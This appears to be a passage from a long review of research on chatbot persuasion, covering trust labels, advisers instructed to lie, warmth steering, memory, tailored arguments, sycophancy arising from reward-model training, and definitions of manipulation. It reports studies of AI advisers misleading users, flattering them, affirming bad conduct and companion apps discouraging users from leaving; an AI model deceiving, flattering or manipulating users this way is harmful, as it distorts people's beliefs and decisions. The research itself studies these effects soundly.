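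The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI and human labels runs from 2.9 points less persuasion to 0.8 points more. The experiment also used topics on which few people have firm views, and its AI label described the AI as an expert. A plainer label on a message about abortion might have a different effect.

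Other experiments have found that people respond less favorably to a message when they think an AI wrote it. In one, cited in the research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged such arguments less persuasive, especially if the alternative was a human expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from what researchers measure. Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match how far it changes their views, so readers may rate an AI's argument lower and still be persuaded by it.

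Telling people that a chatbot is biased against their side has a clearer effect. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

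Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing, and a quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last quarter read this too, along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

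Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The general warning made almost no difference. The partisan warning reduced the fall to 0.93 points, and the version with Altman's photograph reduced it to 0.86, 28% less than with no warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%.

The partisan warning may work partly by giving people a specific reason for doubt, since a source that favours one party may make claims that help that party whether or not they are true. But this doesn't explain why the warnings weakened persuasion even among people whose mistaken belief was more typical of the other party. For example, ChatGPT argued against rent control, which American liberals tend to support. A Republican who has just read that ChatGPT leans left should find that argument more credible, because it goes against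 the supposed bias. Instead, people in this position seem to have concluded that the chatbot favoured the opposing party and then doubted everything it told them.

The warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more than the others. Tomaino saw the reverse in people who thought their partner was an AI. Both studies fit the idea that a chatbot persuades more when people don't argue back. But neither shows that arguing protects people, because those who find a chatbot unconvincing for some other reason will also argue with it more.

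In this experiment the warning made people worse informed, at least by the economists' standards, because the chatbot gave them accurate information. Politicians who call a chatbot biased can therefore reduce its influence whether or not they are right. Companies have a reason to avoid this accusation. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in leading models, and that more users trusted the models when researchers prompted them to be neutral.

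### How the chatbot talks

Most users get no such warning, but everyone notices how a chatbot talks. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply. The assistant was chatty with some people and less conversational with others.

People trusted the chatty version more, even when its errors were blatant, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar think this happens because people normally assume machines are mechanical and lack intuition, but a conversational style keeps that assumption from coming to mind. Every answer was false, so the extra trust was always a mistake. A friendly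 manner would presumably raise trust in correct answers too, so users can't use it to judge which answers are correct.

The researchers also tested ways of prompting people to check. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could not continue until they clicked a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. A third group could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no way to check. The icon alone had no effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so the results from people who had to click are better evidence that checking helps.

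Where people check a chatbot's advice also matters, because its response to a challenge is a poor guide to whether its answer is true. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tested a model's advice by challenging it in the same chat. The more they pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer. MIT Sloan recommends checking a chatbot's answers outside the conversation. Sycophantic chatbots have the opposite fault and give way even when they were right.

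### Learning from a chatbot's record

The best guide to whether to trust a chatbot's advice should be how often it has been right. People judge advice from other people this way, and Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to find out whether they do the same with chatbots. Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. For one question, they had to imagine a billiard ball next to an Earth of the same size and say which had the smoother surface. On average they got about half right, no better than guessing.

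They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a text chat and answered each one again. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. For some participants it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others in half or none of them. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of those four conversations and always disagreed in the fifth. Some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

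The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment and adviser | People advised | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
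| 4, AI | 140 US adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | 123 US adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the adviser had a harder task. In the first two, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had been most sure of and had answered correctly. Even so, an adviser that had always been right until then persuaded two-thirds of those who had received feedback to accept a wrong answer.

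With feedback, people clearly learned from the adviser's record, though not enough. In the first experiment, 61% still took the adviser's word on a question they were unsure about, right after seeing it be wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, people didn't learn at all. Allowing for chance, they followed an adviser that had always been wrong as often as one that had always been right.

People did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when participants without feedback initially rejected an answer, they went on to adopt it 81% of the time if it was true and only 48% of the time if it was false. Yet by the fifth conversation they trusted the adviser that had given them the false answers as much as an honest one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser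 was unreliable. If so, a user can catch a chatbot in several mistakes and still not count them as evidence against its later advice.

People also could not tell why an adviser was wrong. Even those who had seen the correct answers thought mistakes and instructions to mislead were about equally likely explanations. The difference matters outside the laboratory because an adviser that makes mistakes may be reliable on other subjects, while one told to mislead will be wrong wherever that serves the people who instructed it.

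A good record might increase trust by building a bond, or just by showing that the adviser's answers are worth copying. The third experiment tested this by giving another 217 students only a one-line hint naming an answer as correct. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. But when people received feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and only 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. On the researchers' main measure, a good record made hints more persuasive by about as much as it did conversations. This suggests that people were learning how useful the source was, and that five short chats did little to create a bond.

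### Human and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from another participant, who had the same instructions to persuade as the AI. Across all the conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, people already gave way more often to the AI (83% of cases) than to a human (50%).

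A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. People followed an AI that had always been right 35 percentage points more often than one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the difference was 6 points, which may have been due to chance. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its record as a better guide to its future answers. The human advisers were also poor at explaining answers they hadn't chosen. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One defended a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Feedback would have shown that this adviser's answer was right, but the explanation probably did little to build trust.

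The researchers hadn't told participants whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those advised by the AI guessed that it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. The study compared a knowledgeable, fluent machine with ordinary people who had no special knowledge of physics, so it doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot more than an expert or a friend.

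### When the truth has an advantage

If true answers were easier to argue for than false ones, listeners could manage without feedback. Jones and colleagues found that they are easier, but only when the listener is already confident. They pooled the conversations in which the AI's record couldn't affect the result, and estimated that someone 50% sure of their answer was about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. When the listener was 90% sure, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Confident people were much harder to persuade than unsure people if their answer was right, but only slightly harder if it was wrong.

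The advantage also depended on conversation. When people got only a hint, with no discussion, they were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones, so the true answers can't just have looked more plausible. Discussion may expose the weak points of a false position. In a few cases the AI gave up its assigned answer during the conversation, and almost all of those answers were false.

In the last conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued against it. The AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap small enough to be chance. A better persuader may be able to make a convincing case for anything. The AI's advantage when arguing for the truth may also come from its training, because the true answer was normally the one it would have given anyway, and a model may argue better for answers its training favours. If a developer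 trained a model to favour a false answer, the advantage might disappear.

This protection applies in few cases, even at its best. Participants were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Outside the laboratory, people usually consult a chatbot because they are unsure.

### Flattery and careful thinking

The researchers used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking that it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Of these tactics, flattery had the most consistent link with success. An AI adviser that flattered the participant in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them. If advisers that didn't flatter succeeded half the time, those that did would succeed 71% of the time.

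This is a correlation, and an adviser may flatter people who already seem to be starting to agree. To reduce that problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and controlled for what the participant had written before it, but they didn't assign flattery at random. Flattery also isn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

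Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but knowing more about physics, logic or probability did not make students detectably harder to persuade. In the Italian study of weekly discussions, people who enjoyed thinking hard reported changing their minds more. Jones and colleagues used a better measure, because they recorded which answer people chose, while the Italian participants rated their own change.

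### Why trust may stay too high

Together, the four experiments suggest that people start with a lot of trust in a chatbot and lower it only when they see that it was wrong. In the fourth experiment, an AI that was always right gained little from its record, rising from 83% to 90%, partly because it started so high, while one that was right half the time lost a great deal. This would also reconcile the early studies of algorithms, since Dietvorst's participants had seen the program make mistakes.

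The evidence for this has limits. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, mostly women, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used a broader group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so only the student experiments support the finding that people learn nothing without it. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. The questions also made the adviser unusually easy to trust, because they were about subjects such as billiard balls, on which few people have strong feelings. The students might have been slower to trust a chatbot about politics, as the warned participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study were.

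High initial trust can be reasonable. The students got about half of the questions right on their own, and the models could have answered the questions correctly if the researchers hadn't told them to mislead the students. Someone who deferred to an honest chatbot on these questions would do well. The danger is that their trust would stay the same if the chatbot became less accurate or somebody gave it new instructions.

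One small study suggests that long experience doesn't make up for the lack of feedback. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real and discussed them with an AI. They did 21% better with the AI's help during the sessions, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15%. They may have come to rely on the AI's judgement instead of learning to judge for themselves.

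Feedback is rarely as quick or clear outside the laboratory as it was in these experiments. If a chatbot gives the resident the wrong time for her bus, she will find out at the stop. If it wrongly predicts that the bus lane will shorten journeys, she may not find out until a year after the lane opens, when fuel prices and a new school timetable have also changed the traffic. If it recommends a candidate, she will never see how the city would have done under the other candidate.

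## What warmth, memory and flattery add to a chatbot's influence

Many people talk to the same chatbot every day, sometimes about their marriages as well as their work. Suppose the resident has been doing this for a year, and her chatbot tells her that the bus lane will shorten journeys. She may believe the claim because the chatbot has usually been right, or because it gives her a good argument. If she believes the claim because she has grown fond of the chatbot, its influence is relational.

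There is good evidence that people form bonds with chatbots, but much less that those bonds change what people believe about anything else.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure or machine that does not share it as a person would. Horton and Wohl introduced the idea to describe how audiences felt about people on television and radio. Hwang, Li and colleagues point out in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) that chatbots, unlike television stars, can talk back. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), people are more likely to form unusual attachments of this kind when those close to them don't reliably offer emotional security. The paper adds that AI companions appeal to the wish to give care as well as to receive it.

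*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The paper also cites research linking companion-like use with lower wellbeing among regular users, though unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion.

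### A month with a warmer or cooler chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner can create a bond. They used a steering vector to vary its warmth in even steps, as a drug trial varies the dose, and to stop users from undoing the setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

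A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations in one layer while the model is running:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers assembled thousands of pairs of replies, one that tried to build a relationship with the user and one that avoided doing so. A training program adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cool ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector is applied, and in which direction. At 1, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have personal experiences and showed an interest in the user's life. At −1, it was formal and distant, and at 0 it was the ordinary model, a version of Meta's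 Llama 3.1. The steered chatbot barely changed its manner when test messages asked it to, whereas models with only written instructions to be warm or cool changed a great deal.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, from −1 to 1. They also randomly chose whether the person discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

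The table shows average differences in the month-long trial between the two warm settings and the two cool ones, and between emotional and political conversations. The scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cool | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | 0.6 (could be chance) |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
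| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | 11.0 | 5.4 |

In the first session, people found warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cool ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the warm chatbots and come to like the cool ones more.

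Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. These ratings rose in every group, and they were 6 points higher and rose most steeply with warm chatbots. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as for people who had talked to it only once.

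Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependency, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. About one more person showed it for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, and one more for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political conversations with a cool one.

The comparison with dependency may be too strong. The researchers classified people by whether their ratings rose or fell, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness were enough to fit the pattern. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot and finish a month of paid work. Still, people assigned to warm chatbots were sadder to stop than people assigned to cool ones, and because they were assigned at random, the chatbot's manner is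 the likely cause.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered model to the peak.

Some of the bond may come from the user. Hwang and colleagues asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it began to converge on their views of their own companions. People who are used to such relationships seem able to start another one quickly, even with a chatbot that wasn't designed for companionship.

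### Did the month change what people did or believed?

The 2.7-point rise in reliance is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds. The score averaged answers to two questions. One asked whether people had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week, and the other asked whether they wished they could talk to it about problems between sessions. Someone could score higher because she missed the chatbot, without having followed any of its advice.

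Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A bond with the chatbot could explain this, but so could the subject of the conversations. People can act on advice about sleep or family the same evening, while a debate about UK policy gives them little to act on.

The clearest change in belief was about AI itself. After a month, people who had used warm chatbots scored about 5 points higher on belief that AI assistants really are conscious, have feelings or can be hurt, though most participants still thought AI assistants were not conscious. In the single-session trial, the difference was under 1 point and could have been due to chance. However, the researchers did not ask those people until a month later, when a brief effect might have worn off.

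This is a real change in a belief about the world, and nobody had asked the chatbot to cause it. However, it may not show the influence of a bond. The warm versions expressed emotions and claimed to have experiences, so for a month their users heard what sounded like testimony that a machine can feel. That testimony might also have persuaded people who had no fondness for the chatbot. It is also hard to know how far the result extends to other subjects, because a conversation with a warm chatbot can seem to be direct evidence about chatbots but not about unrelated subjects such as bus lanes.

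### What memory adds

In the month-long trial, people noticed whether their chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Those whose chatbot had this memory rated how well it remembered at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the rest. But they did not find it more likeable, engaging or helpful, and saw it as only 3 points more like a friend. A warm manner may partly stand in for memory, since people thought warm chatbots without memory were more personalised than cool ones.

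*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reached a similar result. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships with other people. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality, and the third's received neither. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and the increase was about the same in all three groups.

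The researchers also tested whether memory made people accept bad advice. On the last day, participants listed unusual uses for a household object, believing that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The chatbot suggested some impossible uses. Participants whose chatbot had information about them accepted about as many of these as those whose chatbot had none. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

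After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group whose chatbot had no information about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot feels intrusive when it seems to know people too soon. That can't fully explain the result, because on the first day the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on. It did have instructions on how to personalise its replies, and these may have made its advice worse or its manner odd. Willingness to take advice then rose in all the groups.

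By the end, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. They also thought it more acceptable to seek friendship and care from chatbots than they had five days earlier. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether answering such questions for a week would have led to the same changes by itself.

Memory may have more influence through what people reveal to the chatbot. Participants disclosed more about themselves each day, and the increase was fastest when the chatbot had a memory. These disclosures give a chatbot more material for tailoring its arguments, although earlier experiments found little benefit from tailoring.

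### Warmth and tailoring when the chatbot wants something

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether warmth and tailoring make an assistant's arguments more persuasive. Their 407 participants read about an invented city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended a budget that set money aside for the project's risks, leaving less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve it, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

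The assistant had the same prepared arguments for everyone. With some people it was warm, meaning it praised their questions and used emojis. With others it explained its points using analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. The rest got both or neither.

The plain version of the assistant, with neither warmth nor analogies, changed people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either one alone made the assistant less persuasive, and adding both made it no more persuasive than the plain version. Neither feature had a detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

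Emojis and "Great question" convey only a little warmth, and may seem insincere from an assistant discussing flood risks. The result does not show how much a chatbot would influence a user who had liked it for months. But it fits the earlier finding that attentive listening made people like canvassers more without making the canvassers' stories more persuasive.

Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to a person's values and circumstances worked better. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with a chatbot that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. Matching the chatbot's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. Tailoring its arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%, and moved rankings towards the chatbot's. Yet people did not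 find this version more likeable, trustworthy or correct.

The two studies tailored different things. A gardening analogy gives a gardener no new reason to reject a flood budget. But someone who will soon need her savings has a reason to prefer a steady stock, so an argument based on her situation can be a better one for her. This kind of influence doesn't depend on a bond with the chatbot. It can still mislead, because Rahman and colleagues assigned the rankings without considering what suited each person, and the chatbot could find reasons for any of them.

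Whether people think they are talking to a human or an AI may matter more for closeness than for argument. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human. The participants in the month-long trial became attached even though they knew they were using AI, so an AI label probably slows attachment without preventing it.

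### How training comes to reward flattery

Warmth also affects what a chatbot says. Kirk and colleagues gave their steered model a standard test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than they used in the trials. Within the trial range, the model's performance on most other tests hardly changed. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher found in 2025 that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less accurate and more sycophantic. A user who grows attached to a warm chatbot may therefore be responding partly to its tendency to agree.

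Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it. Developers use people's choices between pairs of replies to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, only the difference between the scores matters:

P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people prefer that one 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the reward model has to score the agreeing reply about 0.405 higher. The developer adjusts the chatbot to write replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving far from how it wrote before. If this training ran to its theoretical end, it would multiply the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.405/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 58, so a chatbot that used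 to agree half the time would agree about 98% of the time.

Real training stops short of that limit, and developers also reward accuracy. But the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. The problem is worst when raters can't check an answer, because a reply that matches their beliefs then looks more accurate as well as more pleasant.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

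The timing of the ratings adds to the problem. People usually rate a reply or a single conversation, and in the month-long trial, warm chatbots had their biggest advantage in the first session. A developer who trains on such ratings will overestimate how much people enjoy a chatbot's warmth a month later.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users said they had done about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all 2,000 writers had, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of the posts. Because the test included only posts the forum had condemned, every disagreement counted as leniency. Taken on its own, the 51% figure may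 therefore exaggerate how lenient the models are.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot avoided endorsing them. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Yet people rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

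These are intentions, and nobody checked who apologised. The comparison also doesn't show which chatbot changed people's minds. In a related experiment with written scenarios, the comparison reply said the person was in the wrong, and the gap in how right people felt was about twice as large. Some of the gap could therefore come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it.

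A later study helps separate the two. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users, one that challenged them, and a neutral one that set out several perspectives. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots every other day or used none of them. Users of the affirming chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than users of the neutral one. In a separate experiment on conflicts, people did not blame the other person more after a single affirming conversation than after a neutral conversation.

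The affirming chatbot still had some effects that the neutral one did not. People said they were more likely to act on its advice, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for much of this preference, but greater certainty did not. People felt more understood as the three weeks went on, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

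This could affect beliefs indirectly. Friends and relatives sometimes tell people that they are wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues worry that an affirming chatbot will weaken the relationships that provide this check. Their evidence partly supports this concern. Users of the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent as much time with other people.

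When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

A chatbot that agrees with someone can also make them more certain through the evidence it selects, even if it never compliments them. Suppose a neighbour thinks it 60% likely that the bus lane will shorten journeys, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He asks a chatbot for examples, and it gives him five cities where buses got faster. He reasons that if bus lanes generally work, three cities in four will report faster buses, and if they don't, half will. Each example then multiplies his odds by 0.75 ÷ 0.5, or 1.5, and five examples take him to about 92%. But if the chatbot picked the cities because they fitted his view,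 it could have found five whether or not bus lanes generally work, so he has learned almost nothing and should still be at about 60%.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a general version of this argument and tests it with a puzzle in which people had to discover a hidden rule about numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Among people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% worked it out, nearly five times the share among people who got their examples from an ordinary version of GPT. GPT tended to supply numbers that fitted the rule people already had in mind.

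Some users discount a chatbot's agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), several people said that a chatbot that always came round to their view was less credible or gave them nothing to think about. Others took its change of mind as a sign that they had argued well, a mistake the researchers thought more likely when its tone was neutral. Open flattery may be easier to notice than a chatbot that calmly concedes the point, but users who notice may still be influenced. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to treat users' conduct as justified, and found that warning labels changed what people thought of it but not how far it influenced them.

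### Can a bond carry a new belief?

In nearly all the experiments on flattery, the chatbot agreed with something the user already thought or had done. The resident's case is different, because she doubts the bus lane will work and her chatbot tells her it will.

Either result is plausible. If she has taken the chatbot's past agreement as a sign of good judgement, she now finds it more credible, which can help it persuade her. But if she values it because it agrees with her, she may stop trusting it after the first serious disagreement. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of 16 people with AI romantic partners that discourage them from leaving, contains examples that fit both ideas. One woman told her companion that she gave up when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and to ask for its judgement more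 often. Another participant turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree with her, and it is hard to say what she would do if it stopped agreeing.

People who depend heavily on companion chatbots may also become less sure of their own judgement, which could leave them more open to new claims. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI for signs of emotional overreliance, such as compulsive use or leaving important decisions to the chatbot. At least one sign appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about a tenth of the users' messages. The researchers found visible harm in 10.5% of conversations, and some users expressed less confidence in their own judgement. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbots lowered users' confidence or whether unsure people seek them out.

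The closest experiments each lack part of what is needed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the chatbot pushed a view that users didn't hold, but they used it mostly for chores and seldom saw its arguments. Jones and colleagues instructed their advisers to build rapport and win the participant's trust, but gave them only five short chats to do it. Long-term companion users have a bond with their chatbot, but a survey showing that they share its opinions would be weak evidence of influence, because people can choose and shape companions that agree with them.

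A bond with a chatbot might affect people's actions more than their beliefs. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to sign petitions, the strategies that taught people the most also changed their opinions the most, with a correlation of 0.85, but learning had no such link with signing. Something other than information got people to sign. A wish to please a familiar companion is one possibility, but these conversations were too short to test it.

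On current evidence, warmth is more likely to bring people back to a chatbot than to make what it says more persuasive. People who had used warm versions for a month were more interested in future AI companionship, but warmth made the assistant in the flood experiment less persuasive. A chatbot that people return to has more chances to give them arguments, and a single argument made openly can change opinions considerably. So warmth could increase a chatbot's influence even if affection for it never made anyone less critical.

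To find out whether affection does more than that, researchers would have to let people get to know a chatbot over several weeks and then have it argue for a claim they doubt. A separate group would hear the same arguments from an unfamiliar chatbot with the same manner. If the familiar chatbot persuaded a larger share of people, and its past accuracy could not explain the difference, the bond would be the likely reason.

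Kirk and colleagues have already collected some of the data. Half of their participants debated UK policies with a chatbot that always argued in favour, and rated their support before and after each debate. Participants also had weekly discussions with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers reserved the results of the moral and charity tasks for a separate paper. Because they assigned warmth at random and repeated the tasks over four weeks, those results could show whether a warm chatbot becomes more persuasive as people grow attached to it.

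## When influence becomes manipulation

Even if a bond with a chatbot makes its arguments more persuasive, the chatbot has not necessarily manipulated anyone. People listen more to friends than to strangers, often for good reasons. Calling influence manipulative is an accusation, and philosophers disagree about what the accusation means.

Three cases help test their answers. In the first, the resident's chatbot gives her thirty true facts in favour of the bus lane and none against it. In the second, a companion app she has talked to for a year says it will be lonely unless she pays for the premium version. In the third, a chatbot says "Trust me" and tells her that the lane will shorten journeys, without giving any reasons.

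### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Good arguments do that too, so this description isn't enough to define manipulation.

One suggestion is that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits the companion app fairly well, since the resident's fondness for it has no bearing on whether the premium version is worth the money. But the account misses some cases of manipulation. The thirty facts give her plenty to reason about. Similarly, a politician with no religious beliefs might quote the Bible so that religious voters will think he is like them. The voters reason sensibly from what they hear, and his plan depends on it. The account also covers too much. Someone who takes a reliable friend's word skips the reasoning she would otherwise have done, but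 the friend hasn't manipulated her.

On a second account, manipulation is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a similar definition to AI and cites evidence that chatbots with hidden incentives can shift users' beliefs during everyday conversations involving advice.

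On this account, the thirty facts are manipulative only if the resident doesn't know that the chatbot is arguing for one side, because if she knew, she could treat them like a lawyer's closing speech. That seems right, but plenty of manipulation is done openly, such as the nagging, guilt trips and threats to sulk listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. The companion app's plea is similar, because the resident can see what the plea is for and may pay anyway. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes another part of the account, the claim that manipulation takes away people's autonomy. It argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence before they say a technology has made people less autonomous.

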